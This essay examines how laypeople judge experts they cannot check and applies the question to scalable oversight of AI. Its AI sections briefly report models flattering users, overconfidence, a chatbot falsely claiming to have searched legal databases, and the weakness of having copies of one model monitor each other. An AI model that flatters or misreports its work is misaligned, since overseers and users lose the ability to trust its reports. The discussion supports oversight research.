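# How laypeople can judge experts they cannot check, and what this means for overseeing AI

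## Relying on people who know more than you

The novice/expert problem is how a person who lacks knowledge of a field can decide whether to trust someone who claims to have it. Patients face it with doctors, and car owners with mechanics. Philosophers treat it as a question about justified belief, and economists treat it as one about markets in which the seller knows what the buyer needs and the buyer does not. AI researchers now work on a version of it because people increasingly have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check.

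Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), a dialogue about temperance, contains an early statement of the problem. Critias proposes that temperance is a "science of science", a knowledge of what one knows and does not know. Socrates asks whether a person with this knowledge could tell a real doctor from a pretender, and concludes that he could not. He would have to judge whether what the doctor says and does about health and disease is right, and he could not do that without knowing medicine. So only a doctor can examine a doctor, much as craftsmen can usually recognise others in their own craft.

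The argument assumes that a patient can test a doctor only by judging whether what he says and does is medically sound. A patient might instead count how many of the doctor's earlier patients recovered, or ask where he trained. Much of the modern literature is about whether such indirect tests work and what assumptions they require.

### Blind trust

The philosopher John Hardwig gave the modern debate one of its starkest formulations in *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985). He lists things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his irregular heartbeat is premature ventricular contraction. He could in principle gather the evidence for some of these beliefs, but not all of them, and he doubts that he has the mathematical ability to read the papers on relativity.

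Hardwig thinks such beliefs can be rational, because a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe a claim. The layperson's reasons are about the expert, who has done the necessary inquiry, and they add nothing to the case for the claim itself. If such reasons did not count, most of what people believe in any complex society would be irrational, and the problem would get worse as the society learned more.

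Relying on experts means losing much of one's independence. Hardwig argues that laypeople may raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can judge them, so the rational course is usually to defer. Laypeople also cannot establish that the expert really is one, since the right questions will expose only the more obvious quacks. In a later article (1991), Hardwig described this kind of trust as "at least partially blind", and then simply called it blind.

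Experts also rely on people who know more than they do for most of their working lives. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups then divided up the analysis, and one of them spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of the data. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. A layperson is therefore anyone who lacks the knowledge to judge a particular claim, which can include a physicist reading part of her own paper.

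In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) objects to the word "blind" because it seems to imply that a layperson cannot be rationally justified in trusting an expert. Hardwig says he wants to avoid this kind of scepticism. Goldman asks whether novices, "while remaining novices", can make justified judgements about which of two rival experts is more credible.

The condition in that question excludes the advice to study medicine, because most patients lack the time, money or ability to do so before they have to decide. It also excludes judging experts the way scientists judge one another, which starts from the scientist's own opinions about the subject. The presence of a rival defeats the popular philosophical reply that people are entitled to believe what others tell them unless they have some reason for doubt, because a listener cannot believe two experts who contradict each other.

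Goldman's solution is to separate the expert's reasons for a conclusion from the layperson's reasons for thinking that one expert has better reasons than the other. He compares the layperson to a juror who did not see the crime but can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good each witness's eyesight is. It is not obvious that a similar test exists for judging cardiologists, and Goldman claims only that laypeople can sometimes get reasons of this kind, not that this is easy.

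On this reading, Hardwig and Goldman are closer than the word "blind" suggests. Hardwig's formula already requires B to have good reasons for trusting A. Goldman takes up the separate and "often excruciating" practical problem that Hardwig sets aside, which is how a patient with conflicting medical opinions can find the better doctor.

### Incompetence and dishonesty

Plato's Socrates mentions in passing a doctor who does not know his business but "pretends or thinks he does". A doctor who pretends is deceiving his patients, while one who thinks he knows is honestly mistaken about himself, but either may do a patient equal harm.

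According to Hardwig, a patient who suspects that her doctor is incompetent would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm it. But she needs no medical knowledge to raise the suspicion that her doctor is lying, has a stake in the outcome or is covering for a colleague, and she may rationally refuse to defer because of it. Hardwig adds that such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to the expert's peers, because peers can test a biased colleague's arguments on their merits, while a layperson can only accept or reject them without testing them.

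Dishonesty and incompetence also need different remedies. Some doctors profit from selling the drugs they prescribe. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) note in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that separating the doctor's practice from the pharmacy removes that temptation, but this doesn't help a patient whose doctor misreads the symptoms in good faith. An examination can screen out experts who don't know enough, but a knowledgeable crook will pass it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model deals with fraud and leaves out differences in experts' ability, so we can learn little from it about competence.

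In practice it is often hard to tell whether an expert is dishonest or mistaken. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person's chance of undergoing one of seven major operations was a third higher than that of a physician or a member of a physician's family. Surgeons may be selling unnecessary operations to people who cannot tell, or they may sincerely recommend too many operations, which patients who know medicine are better at declining. The figure fits both explanations, but a rule that removed the profit from surgery would help much more if the first is correct.

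### What a layperson can check, and when

Even a very technical argument usually contains something that an outsider can verify. Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if it belongs to the expert's field and the layperson cannot verify it himself, and *exoteric* if he can, either at the time or later. Suppose a doctor says that a rash is a fungal infection and will clear up within two weeks if the patient uses a certain cream. The diagnosis is esoteric for the patient, but the prediction becomes exoteric after two weeks, when he can see whether the rash has cleared.

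Laypeople cannot assess some esoteric statements because they don't understand the vocabulary, and cannot assess others even though they understand them perfectly well. The second kind is perhaps more treacherous, since it is easy to mistake following an argument for being able to evaluate it. A layperson who understands every premise may still have no idea what evidence the expert has left out.

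Economists arrived at a similar classification by asking what buyers can find out about a product. The categories come from Phillip Nelson, writing in 1970, and from Michael Darby and Edi Karni, who added the last of them in 1973; the everyday examples here are those of Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. A *search good* is one whose qualities the buyer can inspect before paying, such as clothes. An *experience good* reveals its qualities only in use, as wine does. A *credence good* is one where the buyer does not know which quality he needs, even after he has used what he bought, and car repairs are the standard case. (A separate line of research uses the term for goods such as organic food, where buyers know what they want but cannot tell whether they got it.)

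With credence goods, a good outcome proves little about the expert. Winand Emons (1997) points out in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* that when a mechanic replaces brake shoes too early, the new ones work just as well as if the old ones had been faulty, so the driver cannot tell whether he needed to pay for them. A bad outcome is not conclusive either. A tooth that was sound at the last check-up can start to hurt later, so the pain does not show that the dentist neglected anything.

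Goldman calls a claim exoteric if a layperson can check it and esoteric if they can't. A wine merchant's claim about how a bottle tastes becomes exoteric once the customer tries the wine, but a mechanic's claim that the old brakes were worn out may always stay esoteric. A customer can therefore use the same mechanic many times and learn very little about whether the mechanic is honest.

### Overseeing AI systems

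AI researchers call this problem *scalable oversight*. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. The term also covers proposed solutions. The overseer need not be human. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the aim as finding procedures that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one.

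Software development at AI companies is one example. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Anthropic also reported that, as of August 2026, its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. This definition doesn't require the person to understand what she approves. For example, a researcher might receive a long change to the code that trains the next model. If the tests pass and the model's summary sounds sensible, but she hasn't read the code and has a dozen more changes waiting, she has no good grounds for either approving the change or holding it up.

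An OpenAI researcher writing under the pseudonym roon said that staff had "really no choice" but to have another copy of the company's Astra model read what the first copy had produced. Roon said people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier. One person's account does not show how common the practice is, although a colleague, Daniel Selsam, has said that he barely looks at raw code any more.

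Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers well before its difficulty does. A researcher who lacks only the time to review AI-written code can check a sample and learn something about the rest, but sampling will not help if the code is beyond her. Hardwig's physicists relied on one another because they lacked both the time and the expertise to check everything themselves, and an overseer of AI may well rely on others for the same reasons.

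Asking the model to explain its work does not by itself make the overseer an expert. In a later work also titled *Experts*, Thomas Grundmann imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician for a friend. Max asks his friend whenever he needs an answer, so his answers are almost always right. He is still not a mathematician, because he can't do any of the work himself. If his friend began giving him wrong answers, it is hard to see how Max would notice.

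The distinction between incompetence and dishonesty in experts roughly corresponds to the one between capability and alignment in AI. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if some modest intervention, such as giving it a few good examples, would get it to perform well. They call it misaligned if it is capable in this sense but performs badly when someone simply asks. A misaligned model resembles a dishonest expert because the knowledge is present but does not reach the client, though the definition does not require any intention to deceive.

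They take an example from the researcher Ajeya Cotra that, like Plato's example of the doctor, is about medicine. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any clinician has read, along with a great deal of debunked research and uninformed social media writing. Could a group of people with no medical training get it to give only sound advice, without consulting a clinician or a medical book?

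People who oversee AI have a power that Socrates' layperson lacked, because they can change how the expert behaves. A patient can choose or sue a doctor but cannot retrain one, whereas an overseer can train an AI system with examples, corrections and rewards. This advantage is real but limited, because if the people providing the corrections cannot tell sound advice from advice that merely sounds right, the training will reward both.

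An overseer also gains less from consulting a second copy of an AI model than from consulting a second human expert. A second doctor is worth consulting partly because she trained elsewhere and is likely to make different mistakes. Two copies of one model had the same training, so both have any errors it introduced. Goldman discusses a guru whose followers adopt his every opinion and are "merely his clones"; even a thousand of them agreeing with him should not make anyone more confident that he is right. A second copy of a model is more useful than such a follower because it may catch a mistake that the first made by chance, but it is much less likely to catch one that they share. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly points out that AI agents assigned to monitor other agents are exposed to the same risks as the agents they monitor.

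### Five answers

Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have proposed five answers to the problem. The most familiar is to judge experts by outward signs of reliability, such as credentials, agreement among specialists and a record of past answers. A more pessimistic answer is that such signs are useful but only extend trust the layperson already has, since a credential is only as trustworthy as the body that awarded it. Economists prefer to change experts' incentives so that they gain more from honest service than from cheating. Some AI researchers favour debate, in which two systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than either. The fifth answer is to keep some ability to check the work directly, even if only a small part of it.

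## The case for judging experts by outward signs

A patient who knows no cardiology can still find out where a cardiologist trained, whether her colleagues agree with her and who funds her research. People who favour judging experts by such outward signs think the signs can give a layperson good reason to trust one expert more than another, which is often all the layperson needs to make a decision. They accept that no sign proves a diagnosis right.

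Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might have when two experts disagree:

- the arguments that each expert gives for her own view and against her rival's
- agreement from other experts with one side or the other
- appraisals by "meta-experts", who can judge expertise in the field, including the appraisals behind formal credentials
- each expert's interests and biases
- each expert's track record

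Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best of the five sources of evidence, but laypeople can seldom find it out. A juror, for example, cannot look up how often each witness has been right.

### Arguments

An argument can justify a layperson's belief in two ways. Goldman calls the justification *direct* when the layperson has good reason to believe the premises and can see that they support the conclusion. This seldom happens when experts disagree, because the layperson cannot check many of the premises and the rival expert disputes how well they support the conclusion.

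*Indirect* justification relies on how the experts argue. Suppose two engineers disagree at a public meeting about whether a bridge is safe. The first offers a rebuttal whenever the second cites evidence, but the second never manages to rebut the first's evidence. A resident in the audience cannot tell whether the rebuttals are correct. Goldman argues that she may still infer that the first engineer probably knows more, because that would best explain the pattern, and is therefore more likely to be right. He calls the first engineer's advantage *dialectical superiority*, by which he means more than skill at debating.

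The first inference fails if something other than knowledge explains the performance. Goldman puts much less weight on quick, smooth answers, since a well-coached witness can give those too. He cites the legal philosopher Scott Brewer, who warns in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998) that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people will pay a lot of money for it, as they do in adversarial courts.

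Grundmann doubts that performance in debate deserves much weight. A quack may raise as many objections as a competent scientist and answer questions just as fast. A layperson could solve this by counting only the good objections, but would need some expertise to pick them out.

He illustrates the danger with a German television debate about the health effects of nitrogen oxides, held in January 2019, when cities were considering bans on diesel cars. Dieter Köhler, a lung specialist and hospital director, argued that slightly exceeding the legal limit could not be harmful, since smokers inhale far higher concentrations without dying within months. His opponent, an epidemiologist who researched the subject and had the support of most of the field, argued awkwardly and kept citing numbers and studies. Both men were professors, and Köhler came across as slightly more convincing.

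The debate is good evidence against trusting polish, but weaker evidence against Goldman's test, which depends on whose evidence went unanswered. An epidemiologist who kept citing studies may have done quite well on that test. Few viewers would have kept track of the unanswered evidence, though, which limits the test's practical use.

### Agreement, credentials and interests

Grundmann relies instead on agreement among experts. A layperson must first know who the experts are, so he starts with membership of the scientific community. When science works properly, it selects people for training and talent, rewards rigour and lets its members compete openly. The layperson can then side with the view that most scientists in the field share. She should withdraw her trust if she learns that the field has stopped working this way, as Soviet biology did under Lysenko.

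Goldman treats credentials as another kind of agreement. A medical school certifies students who have mastered what it considers the fundamental methods and basic facts. This partly answers Socrates, because even if only a doctor can examine a doctor, a patient can read the result.

The result also reflects the examiners' mistakes. Goldman mentions Robyn Dawes (1994), who doubted that mental health professionals had real expertise, despite the importance their profession attached to credentials. Credentials can also go out of date. Grundmann gives the example of a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS.

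Credentials are more trustworthy when someone has tested the people who award them. If a surgeon's patients visibly recover more often than other surgeons' patients, people have some reason to trust the younger surgeons she trains. Goldman thinks a few experts with verified track records can support trust in many others this way.

An expert's interests are often easier for a layperson to discover. If two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, it makes sense to favour the other. Interests can also distort sincere opinions. Goldman cites a study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues (1999) of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the analyses funded by nonprofit organisations, compared with 5% of those funded by pharmaceutical companies.

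The gap could come from bias among the company-funded researchers, but companies may also prefer to pay for analyses of drugs they already expect to do well. In that case, many of the favourable conclusions could be sound. On either explanation, an unfavourable conclusion in a company-funded study deserves particular attention because it went against the funder's interest.

A bias that a whole field shares is much harder for outsiders to detect. Researchers who compete with other fields for money may all exaggerate the strength of their evidence, and a layperson who consults more of them will hear the same exaggeration again.

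### Judging a public dispute

Democratic governments base many policies on science that most voters cannot evaluate. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argues that such policies can still be democratically legitimate if voters can judge whom to trust. She assumes voters have only a high-school education and access to the web, and she counts information as accessible only if it appears in the first few results of a simple search or in prominent links from those results.

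Voters should first ask how much expertise a speaker has. Anderson ranks people, from lowest to highest, as laypeople, science graduates, scientists from other fields, those who publish research in the field, and the field's leaders. A speaker's word deserves more weight with each step up, and the increase is especially large near the top. Voters should then look for signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest, faked or cherry-picked data and persistent misrepresentation of opponents.

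Her third criterion is *epistemic responsibility*, which means answering to other people who know the subject. Scientists fail it if they avoid peer review, take their ideas to the press before making their case to experts, or keep repeating a claim that others have publicly refuted. Suppose someone says that there are no transitional fossils between species, and a palaeontologist responds with a series of fossils that leads from four-legged land mammals to modern whales. If the first speaker just repeats his claim, even a listener who knows no palaeontology can see that he hasn't replied. But the test detects only crude evasion, so he would have passed if he had answered, wrongly, that two of the fossils were reptiles.

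Finally, voters should find out whether trustworthy experts agree, using reviews of the research, surveys of scientists and statements by leading scientific bodies. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until a consensus forms and then to accept it, even if a handful of scientists dissent.

She tests the criteria on the American dispute about whether humans are warming the climate. A voter who searched for "global warming" at the time would have found the Wikipedia article, which led to the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The report put the chance that humans had caused most of the recent warming at 90% or more. The voter would also have found a 2004 survey of published papers, of which 75% accepted the theory, 25% took no position and none rejected it. In a survey of scientists, 97% of the climatologists who actively published on climate change agreed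 that human activity contributed significantly.

Opponents of the theory also had numbers to cite, including a petition with a claimed 31,072 signers. Only 1,400 of them said they had a PhD in a climate-related subject. When *Scientific American* took a random sample of 30 from this group, it found one active researcher and six people who would no longer sign. The petition had also gone out with a report whose layout and fake volume number made it look like an article from a prestigious journal.

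The two sides also responded differently to criticism. After critics attacked a reconstruction of temperatures over the past thousand years, one of its authors published new work with corrections and better data. The US National Academy of Sciences later investigated the original reconstruction and found errors, but confirmed the substance of the result. Opponents of the theory ignored both the new work and the investigation, and went on alleging fraud.

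This is an easy case for Anderson's criteria, because they all point the same way and the consensus is very large. They would help less with a new question that still divides scientists.

Even in this case, many Americans did not reach the conclusion Anderson thinks was easy. In a 2010 Gallup poll, only 50% believed that most scientists thought warming was occurring, down from 65% in 2006. She blames misleading media reports, the separation of people with different politics, and a tendency to judge experts by whether their claims suit one's values.

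An experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues supports the last of these explanations. Participants saw photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed authors on climate science. When an author described global warming as a high risk, 89% of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values agreed that he was a trustworthy expert, compared with 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When the same author described the risk as low, 51% of the first group and 86% of the second agreed. The credentials were the same in both cases, so many participants must have judged the expert by his conclusion.

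In *Can Novices Trust Themselves to Choose Trustworthy Experts?* (2020), Johnny Brennan recommends that laypeople monitor their own judgement as well as the expert's. A participant in Kahan's experiment, for example, could have asked himself whether the same degree would have impressed him as much if its holder had said the opposite.

### Rival experts in court

Unlike a voter, who can suspend judgement, a jury has to reach a verdict. In 1901 the American jurist Learned Hand asked how jurors could choose between conflicting experts, when courts call experts because jurors cannot judge such matters themselves. The parties also pick their own witnesses. *Trials & tribulations*, an essay on science in the courts, quotes the US Supreme Court's 1858 complaint that opposite opinions from professed experts "may be obtained in any amount".

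*No Need to Toss a Coin* describes Brewer's standard of "intellectual due process", under which a legal decision is not legally justified if it is epistemically arbitrary, meaning roughly that the court had no good reason to believe one side over the other. A jury that simply picks the more confident witness would therefore wrong the losing party even if that witness was right. Brewer doubted that credentials or demeanour usually give a non-expert good enough reasons, and he favoured giving the decision to someone with both legal authority and scientific training.

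American courts have tended to rely on agreement among scientists instead. From 1923 to 1993, the governing test for admitting scientific testimony was whether the principle behind it had "gained general acceptance" in its field. The Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision made general acceptance one of four criteria for judges to weigh, along with peer review. But *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* cautions that judges may themselves be unable to tell sound testimony from unsound.

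Cheng's *The Consensus Rule* proposes that courts ask jurors whether the scientific community believes that drug A causes disease X, and leave the question of whether it does to the scientists. This would turn one of Goldman's signs into a rule of law. It suits jurors' abilities better, because they can find out what scientists think without doing the science themselves. The rule helps less when scientists have barely studied the question, and the parties could still argue about who belongs to the relevant community.

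### Which signs carry over to AI systems

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can be an authority. Some hold that an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons for its judgements. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, instead asks whether the system is better placed than its user to provide reliable information. A system that reads medical scans more accurately than doctors could then count as an *artificial epistemic authority*, whether or not it believes anything. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, also set belief aside and look at what such systems do. This approach seems more useful for a user deciding whether to act on an answer, since she mainly needs to know how likely it is to be right.

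Arguments are a much weaker sign of expertise when they come from a language model. Magnus points out in *On trusting chatbots* that writing like a physicist is normally some evidence of knowing physics, because people tend to learn the subject while they pick up the language. A language model can write like an expert whether or not the content is correct. It can also reply to almost any objection, so it will rarely fail Anderson's test by just repeating itself, and a user would learn little from seeing it pass.

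Marchal and colleagues want AI systems to set out the evidence for a claim, how they weighed conflicting evidence, and what would show the claim to be wrong. This would help users who can check some of that evidence, but it may only give others more text to take on trust. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning can be a plausible explanation for an answer it had already reached.

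Test results are the closest thing AI systems have to credentials. Models already take standard tests in law and medicine, and Marchal and colleagues propose requiring systems to reach an agreed level of competence in a field before wide deployment, with human experts supervising the tests. Examiners can test a model more thoroughly than a medical student, because they can put thousands of questions to the same version of the model.

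It is less clear how far a good result extends beyond the questions on the test. Magnus notes that if a source is right about everything a reader already knows, it would normally be a coincidence for its reliability to end exactly where the reader's knowledge does. But in 2023, ChatGPT 3.5 could give him a good account of a well-known argument in the philosophy of science and then a completely wrong account of an obscure related thesis.

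That model is now old, and some of its limitations are gone. In a case Magnus describes, ChatGPT assured a lawyer that it had found certain court cases in legal databases, which it could not search. The research agents that Marchal and colleagues describe do search many sources and check them against each other. But developers still change their systems, so a test result may apply only to a version that people no longer use. Magnus observes that when a chatbot stops giving an answer that people have ridiculed, it may have improved in general, or its developer may have fixed only that answer.

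Conflicts of interest take a different form with AI. An AI system has no salary to protect, and Lange suggests that this could reduce such conflicts. But its developer has a financial stake, and training can introduce biases of its own. According to Marchal and colleagues, models pursue accuracy largely because training rewards it, and they may also flatter users by confirming false beliefs. A layperson can easily find out which company made a model, but not what its training rewarded. She can also ask who paid for the model's tests, and Friedberg's cancer-drug figures are a reason to look for tests that the developer did not fund.

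Agreement between AI systems is easy to get but hard to interpret. Magnus thinks consulting several chatbots is little better than consulting one. Marchal and colleagues warn that systems with overlapping training data may come to frame problems and weigh evidence in the same ways.

Other signs have no clear counterpart in AI systems. Lange says that these systems lack the "failure markers" of human experts, such as hesitation and self-doubt. This is too strong for chatbots, which can write that they are unsure. But such statements may not match how likely the answer is to be right, and Marchal and colleagues report that models tend to be overconfident.

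Anderson's test of responsibility also assumes that the expert has a reputation among her peers, which she can damage by dodging their criticism, but a chatbot has no such reputation. Marchal and colleagues think society will have to build substitutes, including new credentialing systems and records of which AI system produced a claim and on whose authority.

Even if a user has good evidence that a system is reliable, she still has to decide what to do with her own opinion. One view, *preemptionism*, is that she should replace her own reasons with the system's verdict, because mixing in her less reliable judgement would make her wrong more often. Lange rejects this, partly because users may wrongly assume that the system has already considered everything they know. He would have them withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

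- the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees
- the user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider

Otherwise they should defer, so in ordinary cases his view is closer to preemptionism than it first appears. The first three conditions resemble Goldman's signs, and a layperson could in principle look for them. The fourth is harder to check, because someone who does not know a field often cannot tell which of her own reasons matter. She can sometimes get around this by giving the system the missing information, such as another medicine she takes, and asking again. Lange thought in 2025 that few systems would easily qualify for this deference, though some medical imaging systems came close after rigorous clinical testing for a narrow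 task.

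## The case that outward signs cannot rescue a layperson

Goldman and Anderson think that outward signs can show a layperson which of two rival experts to trust. The philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that their signs track reliability and that people use them all the time. Goldman also wanted the signs to distinguish laypeople who trust well from those who trust badly, and Levy denies that they can. Someone who believes climate scientists and someone who believes their critics may both have checked credentials, funding and support from other specialists, and been satisfied with what they found.

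His argument has five steps:

1. When a dispute lasts, both sides usually display the signs. Each has professors, publications and answers to the other's objections.
2. The layperson therefore has to judge how much a sign is worth in this case, for example whether the experts on one side agree for good reasons.
3. Judging that takes knowledge of the field, which she lacks.
4. She falls back on the universities, journals and news outlets she already trusts, and uses the signs to extend that trust to new people and claims.
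5. If she started with the wrong sources, the signs will lead her to more of them.

Most of the argument rests on the third step, which Levy defends by going through the signs.

### Polished argument and suspect consensus

Levy shares Grundmann's worry that laypeople cannot tell good rebuttals from merely smooth ones. He goes further in expecting a well-prepared debater to outshine an expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater. He grants that Goldman's test still exposes people who know little about the subject.

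Consensus is harder for him to dismiss, because he accepts that it is strong evidence and easy to find. Shrewd dissenters therefore admit that most scientists disagree with them, but claim that those scientists copy one another or hide their doubts. If that were true, the agreement would be much weaker evidence.

A layperson cannot judge scientists by whether they rely on one another, because good scientists do so constantly, as Hardwig's physicists did. A biologist may dismiss a whole line of research because her colleagues have abandoned it. The healthy amount of reliance varies by field, and Levy thinks only insiders can tell when it has gone too far. Citation counts are also ambiguous, since scientists may ignore a dissenter because his work is poor or because they have closed ranks against him.

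Defenders of a consensus often argue that anyone who overturned it would become famous, so someone would have done it if they could. Levy answers that overturning a theory as broad as evolution would take more than one experiment. It would take years of research and help from many laboratories, and researchers in the field who disliked the project might never let it start. Levy does not think climate science is corrupt in this way, but he argues that a layperson who seriously wonders whether it is has no good way to find out.

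### Epistemic trespassing

Levy compares the layperson's position to that of an expert who strays into someone else's field. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, gives the example of Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace. Pauling later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers ran studies and found no such effects, he accused them of fraud and careless science.

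Ballantyne says an expert needs both enough of a field's evidence and the skills to interpret it. An outsider who knows he lacks either has reason to be less confident, unless he has a good defence, such as showing that the field has no relevant evidence, that his own evidence settles the question, or that his skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks outsiders can seldom show any of these, and an outsider whose skills do carry over may still lack the evidence.

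Levy argues that if a brilliant chemist is unreliable about medicine, a person with no scientific training will be at least as unreliable. In his view, choosing between rival experts in a lasting dispute amounts to deciding a question in their field. A layperson who realises she has done this should distrust her conclusion.

The comparison with trespassing is the most questionable part of the argument. Pauling judged whether vitamin C treats cancer, whereas someone who notices that makers of vitamin C paid for his campaign is not making a judgment about vitamins. Levy answers that rival experts usually both have interests, and that only someone who knows the field can say whose are more distorting. The comparison is therefore strongest when both sides show the same warning sign, and much weaker when only one does.

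Ballantyne's complaint is also about confident opinions. He leaves laypeople aside in the essay and allows that people may reasonably investigate questions beyond their competence. A patient who has to choose between doctors, and follows the one she thinks is somewhat more likely to be right, is claiming less than Pauling did.

It can also be hard to say who is trespassing. The Noahpinion blog essay *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objects that Ballantyne never explains who gets to assign a field to a particular group. Levy raises a similar difficulty with William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are causing climate change. Brennan counts him as a trespasser, but climate science draws on physics, so a layperson cannot reach that verdict from his job title alone. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley accept that outsiders can defend themselves more often than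 most philosophers have recognised, but add that a justified outsider must also have a refined sense of how and to whom to defer, which a layperson tends to lack.

### Starting in the wrong place

Levy points out that the average Fox News viewer and the average *New York Times* reader both judge their outlet's experts by a caption or short introduction. They assume the outlet chose well and don't check credentials. On his account, they reason in the same way from different starting points. Telling Fox viewers to check credentials would not help much, because they would probably find credentials from institutions they accept.

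People extend distrust in the same way. A reader may discount industry-funded research partly because sources she trusts have told her that the money corrupts it. The tobacco industry made such corruption harder to spot by funding research into real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking.

*Misplaced trust in expertise* describes an especially difficult case, the "rogue expert", who is competent in a field but repeatedly makes claims about some topic within it without adequate reasons. One example is Luc Montagnier, who shared the 2008 Nobel Prize in medicine and later made wild claims about Covid-19 vaccines. A rogue expert has most of the outward signs of expertise. If other scientists denounce him, his followers can take this as evidence that he has offended powerful people.

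The same paper cites surveys in which 76% of American adults in 2016, and 77% in 2021, were confident that scientists act in the public interest. These figures fit Levy's view that people with false beliefs often trust the wrong experts rather than none, but they support it only weakly, because the surveys don't show which scientists respondents had in mind. The paper is also less pessimistic than Levy. It holds that laypeople have some defence, because warning signs are often available and a rogue expert damages his own record as he makes more unfounded claims.

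### Cognitive islands

In some fields, laypeople can see when an expert fails. Anyone can test a self-described axe-thrower by asking him to hit a target. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field *obvious* if ordinary adults can read the result of a test like this. The test may apply to a whole profession rather than one expert. Most people cannot follow an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but they can see that planes rarely crash, which gives them a reason to trust the profession's licences.

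Such a test can rule out only the failures it would detect. Levy remarks that he can tell whether ChatGPT is working without knowing how it functions, because when it breaks down it produces obvious nonsense or nothing. But this test would miss an answer that is fluent and wrong.

In a *subtle* field, outsiders cannot interpret the results of any such test. Nguyen gives particle physics as a possible example, but it is linked to an obvious field, nuclear engineering. Nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and the public can see that reactors work, so people who trust the engineers have some reason to trust the physicists too.

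A *cognitive island* is a subtle field with no such link, where only an expert can recognise another expert. Nguyen thinks the likeliest examples are morality and art. A cruel person will not recognise good moral advice, and no other field depends on the verdicts of jazz critics. Some fields are more isolated than others. Nguyen suggests that high finance may have worked like an island for a time before the mortgage crash, because it was so hard for outsiders to check.

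The philosopher Michael Cholbi concluded that moral experts are useless, because only people who lack moral expertise need their advice, and those people cannot recognise them. Nguyen replies that most people have partial expertise. A man who knows that he often misjudges which jokes are racially offensive can trust a friend about them if the friend judges well on moral questions that the man does understand. He can also recognise someone who knows more than he does if her arguments keep changing his mind and seem better than his own when he looks back.

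In both cases, however, he uses his own moral judgement to choose his adviser. If that judgement is badly wrong, he will pick people who share his errors. Their agreement will make him more confident, and he will choose his next advisers by the same faulty standard. Nguyen calls this a *runaway echo chamber*. It can arise under three conditions:

- people rely on experts to check their own views and abilities
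- they use those same views and abilities to choose the experts
- nothing independent of those abilities would reveal a mistake

A group can fall into the same trap when like-minded people come together and treat one another's agreement as confirmation. Nguyen suggests that this could happen in economics, if it is a subtle field. Free-market economists and Marxists would each give weight to support from their own side and dismiss the other side as hopelessly wrong. This could happen even if nobody were lazy or dishonest, whereas the echo chambers described in Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* depend on members actively excluding and discrediting outsiders.

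Listening to everyone does not easily solve the layperson's problem. Nguyen cites computer simulations by Bert Baumgaertner in which agents who did not filter their sources did well only if confident agents were also more likely to be right. Otherwise, the most entrenched beliefs spread. Willis (2026) argues in *A social defense of strategic epistemic isolation* that a group's isolation can sometimes help the wider community make progress. But this does not help a member of a group that has gone wrong.

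Nguyen and Levy disagree about why climate denial lasts. Nguyen does not consider climate science an island, since outsiders can test some of its claims. He therefore thinks that only something like a preference for comfort over evidence can explain the denial. Levy thinks denial can persist among people who reason no worse than anyone else. His view is more convincing when laypeople have to get the results of tests from one side of the dispute. A passenger knows for herself that her plane landed safely, but she learns about average global temperatures from scientists and journalists, and climate sceptics say the records have been manipulated.

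Even a count of deaths can be hard to interpret. Levy considers the dispute about whether Covid-19 lockdowns did more harm than good. The answer depends partly on how recessions affect health. One study linked the 2008 recession to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries, but there is also evidence that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions.

### What a layperson can still do

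Levy concedes in a footnote that judging between two answers arguably takes less knowledge than producing one. Rival experts usually agree about some things, and a layperson can reason from those points. If two doctors disagree about a lump but agree that a biopsy would settle it, the patient can ask for the biopsy. This works less well if one side is dishonest, because that side can dispute the test too.

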